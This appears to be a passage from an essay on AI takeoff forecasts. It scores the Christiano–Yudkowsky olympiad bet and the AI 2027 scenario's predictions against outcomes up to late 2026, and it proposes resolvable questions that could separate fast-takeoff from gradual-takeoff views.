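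In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold, so Yudkowsky won. He had not said that the event was likely, but he had given it at least twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result favours him by about 2 to 1. If no AI had won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by only 92 to 84, or about 1.1 to 1.

Christiano said beforehand that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, because it would suggest that progress depends more on bursts of engineering effort than on smooth improvement with scale. That update roughly doubles the odds, since doubling 3 to 7 gives 6 to 7, or 46 percent. Stating it in advance made it harder for him to explain the result away later.

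Still, the bet was about a date, not about how smooth progress would be. A year before the gold medals, Google DeepMind's systems had scored one point below the gold threshold, though they took much longer than the contest allows. Christiano's theory of precursors would predict a near miss before a success. The olympiad results could therefore suggest that AI was progressing faster than Christiano thought, but also fairly smoothly.

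By November 2026 Christiano was much more alarmed. He runs the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, and had recently joined OpenAI's board. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that he saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slowed the work down. World output was still growing at an ordinary rate. If AI became superintelligent that soon and output then doubled within a year, output would not have time to complete a four-year doubling first, and Christiano would be wrong by the test he proposed.

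That wouldn't make Yudkowsky right about everything. Christiano had also predicted that AI would be mediocre at improving itself before it was great at it. METR estimated that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's progress while people still ran the research, much as he had described. So far, his prediction about the technology has been more accurate than his prediction about the economy.

### The AI Futures Project's dates

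*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which AI takes over coding at a leading company early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and his colleagues called 2027 the most likely single year, though their median dates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo already had a good record, since a scenario he wrote in 2021 about the years up to 2026 had held up surprisingly well.

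The story contained many numbers that people could check. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the story's pace. Other ways of averaging the same predictions gave figures from 58 to 84 percent, and by July the overall figure had risen to about 75 percent. At a constant 65 percent, the story's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, lasting about 18 months instead of 12. Todd considers the story one of the most accurate forecasts he examined, even though it was too fast on most measures.

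The story was too slow on other points. It had the largest AI company earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion. A larger surprise came when Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's later report on Anthropic that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the acceleration five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had implied a chance below 4 percent of a speedup that large by November.

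The project's forecasts have moved a lot in response to such news. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave slightly earlier dates again, and the forecasters felt somewhat more confident because they had better methods. By November they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

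Forecasters should change their minds in response to new evidence, and this group has published its reasons each time. But a median that can move by more than a year within a few months isn't reliable to within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is harsher about the November revisions by this group and others. He asks what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, since the companies had been describing the acceleration for months.

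The pattern of errors matters more for takeoff than the dates do. The project's scenario predicted overly fast progress on most measures of what AI could do, but its model predicted too little research speedup from AI. Predicting a takeoff requires knowing how much a given level of AI capability speeds up research, and the project appears to have underestimated this. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusion. The error may be smaller than it seems, because METR would not have been surprised by a total speedup of only 1.3.

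### Right in direction

Some sceptics think believers in fast progress are partly right. Richard Ngo, whom Lambert quotes, predicts that they will turn out "directionally correct" but "factually wrong", with no superintelligence within eight years. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) doubts that self-improvement will be as fast, or superintelligence as powerful, as believers think, but notes that even the strongest sceptical arguments are not objections to the believers' view of where AI is heading.

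How much credit a forecaster deserves for getting the direction right depends on how far off the forecast was. Suppose a believer predicts that AI will make progress 10 times as fast by a certain date, and a sceptic predicts no change. If progress turns out to be 5 times as fast, the believer was off by a factor of 2 and the sceptic by a factor of 5. If progress is only twice as fast, the believer was still right about the direction but was off by a factor of 5, while the sceptic was off by a factor of 2 and made the better forecast.

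Ngo and Williams are also making a forecast when they say that believers will prove wrong about speed. Past believers such as Good and Yudkowsky did name dates that were far too early. But most people who expected fast progress have been too cautious about recent milestones. The 421 forecasters in 2025 expected faster progress than almost anyone, and AI companies still earned nearly twice as much as those forecasters predicted. Ngo has at least named a period, so people will know by about 2034 whether he was right.

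Getting the direction right helps a good deal in deciding whether to prepare for large changes, but much less in a dispute about takeoff speed. Naam agrees that AI helps to improve AI, so he has the direction right too, but he thinks the feedback is far too weak to run away. The disagreement is about degree, specifically whether r is above or below 1 and how tight the bottlenecks are.

### Questions that could score takeoff intuitions

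The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe that destroys humanity's future by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

According to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Kokotajlo gives more than 50 percent to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gives about 20 percent. If this happens by then, the result will favour Kokotajlo's forecast over Erdil's by at least 2.5 to 1. If it doesn't, the result will favour Erdil's by at least 1.6 to 1. Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and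 control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year and presumably thinks it could do both, so AI achieving them would be little evidence for either forecaster over the other.

The questions below are meant to distinguish more clearly between views of takeoff. Anyone with a strong intuition could write down a probability for each one now.

| Question | Deadline | Who gains from a "yes" |
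|---|---|---|
| Will an outside evaluator with access to a leading company estimate that AI alone has made its overall progress at least 4 times as fast? | 31 December 2027 | People who expect a fast takeoff |
| In a randomised trial at an AI company, will teams with half the usual computing power improve software at least 75 percent as fast as other teams? | 30 June 2028 | People who doubt that computing power is a tight bottleneck |
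| Will a leading company train a new flagship model from scratch in under 30 days? | 31 December 2028 | People who expect runaway growth |
| Will world output grow by at least 10 percent in a calendar year? | 31 December 2030 | People who expect a gradual takeoff with large economic effects |
| Once a company would sooner lose its human researchers than its AI, will AI surpass top experts at virtually every task within 12 months? | 31 December 2030 | People who expect a fast takeoff |

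The first question's threshold of 4 is demanding but not absurd. AI's contribution was about 1.7 in October 2026, where 1 means no speedup. To reach 4 by the end of 2027, the excess over 1 would have to double roughly every seven months.

The 75 percent in the trial comes from the simple model that gives labour and computing power fixed weights. If computing power has a weight of two thirds, as Ho and Whitfill guessed, halving it should leave teams working 63 percent as fast. With equal weights, they should work 71 percent as fast. A result above 75 percent would mean that computing power matters less than either assumption implies, at least for experiments of the size tested.

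Training time matters because Ord's runaway growth requires ever shorter rounds. A company could meet the 30-day threshold by training a smaller model or buying more chips, so the question should count only a model that beats the company's previous best without using more chips.

The question about world output could have settled part of the argument between Christiano and Yudkowsky. A "yes" would favour Christiano's original view, but a "no" would fit Yudkowsky's view and a complete sceptic's equally well. Distinguishing those two views also requires the question about AI's contribution to progress, on which Yudkowsky and the sceptic should disagree.

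The question about the 12 months after AI replaces a company's researchers is closest to takeoff, but it will have an answer only if the first milestone arrives by the end of 2029. AI systems could also attempt it. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to find out how well this holds for conditional questions ("if this happens, will that?").

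Believers and sceptics also need to agree beforehand on how to score forecasts if governments or companies deliberately slow AI down. Lifland and Christiano both assume in their forecasts that this won't happen. Without a rule, a believer whose prediction fails could blame a pause of a few weeks. They could agree, for example, to cancel a question only if a binding limit on training or AI research lasts at least three months before the deadline, and otherwise to score it as it stands.
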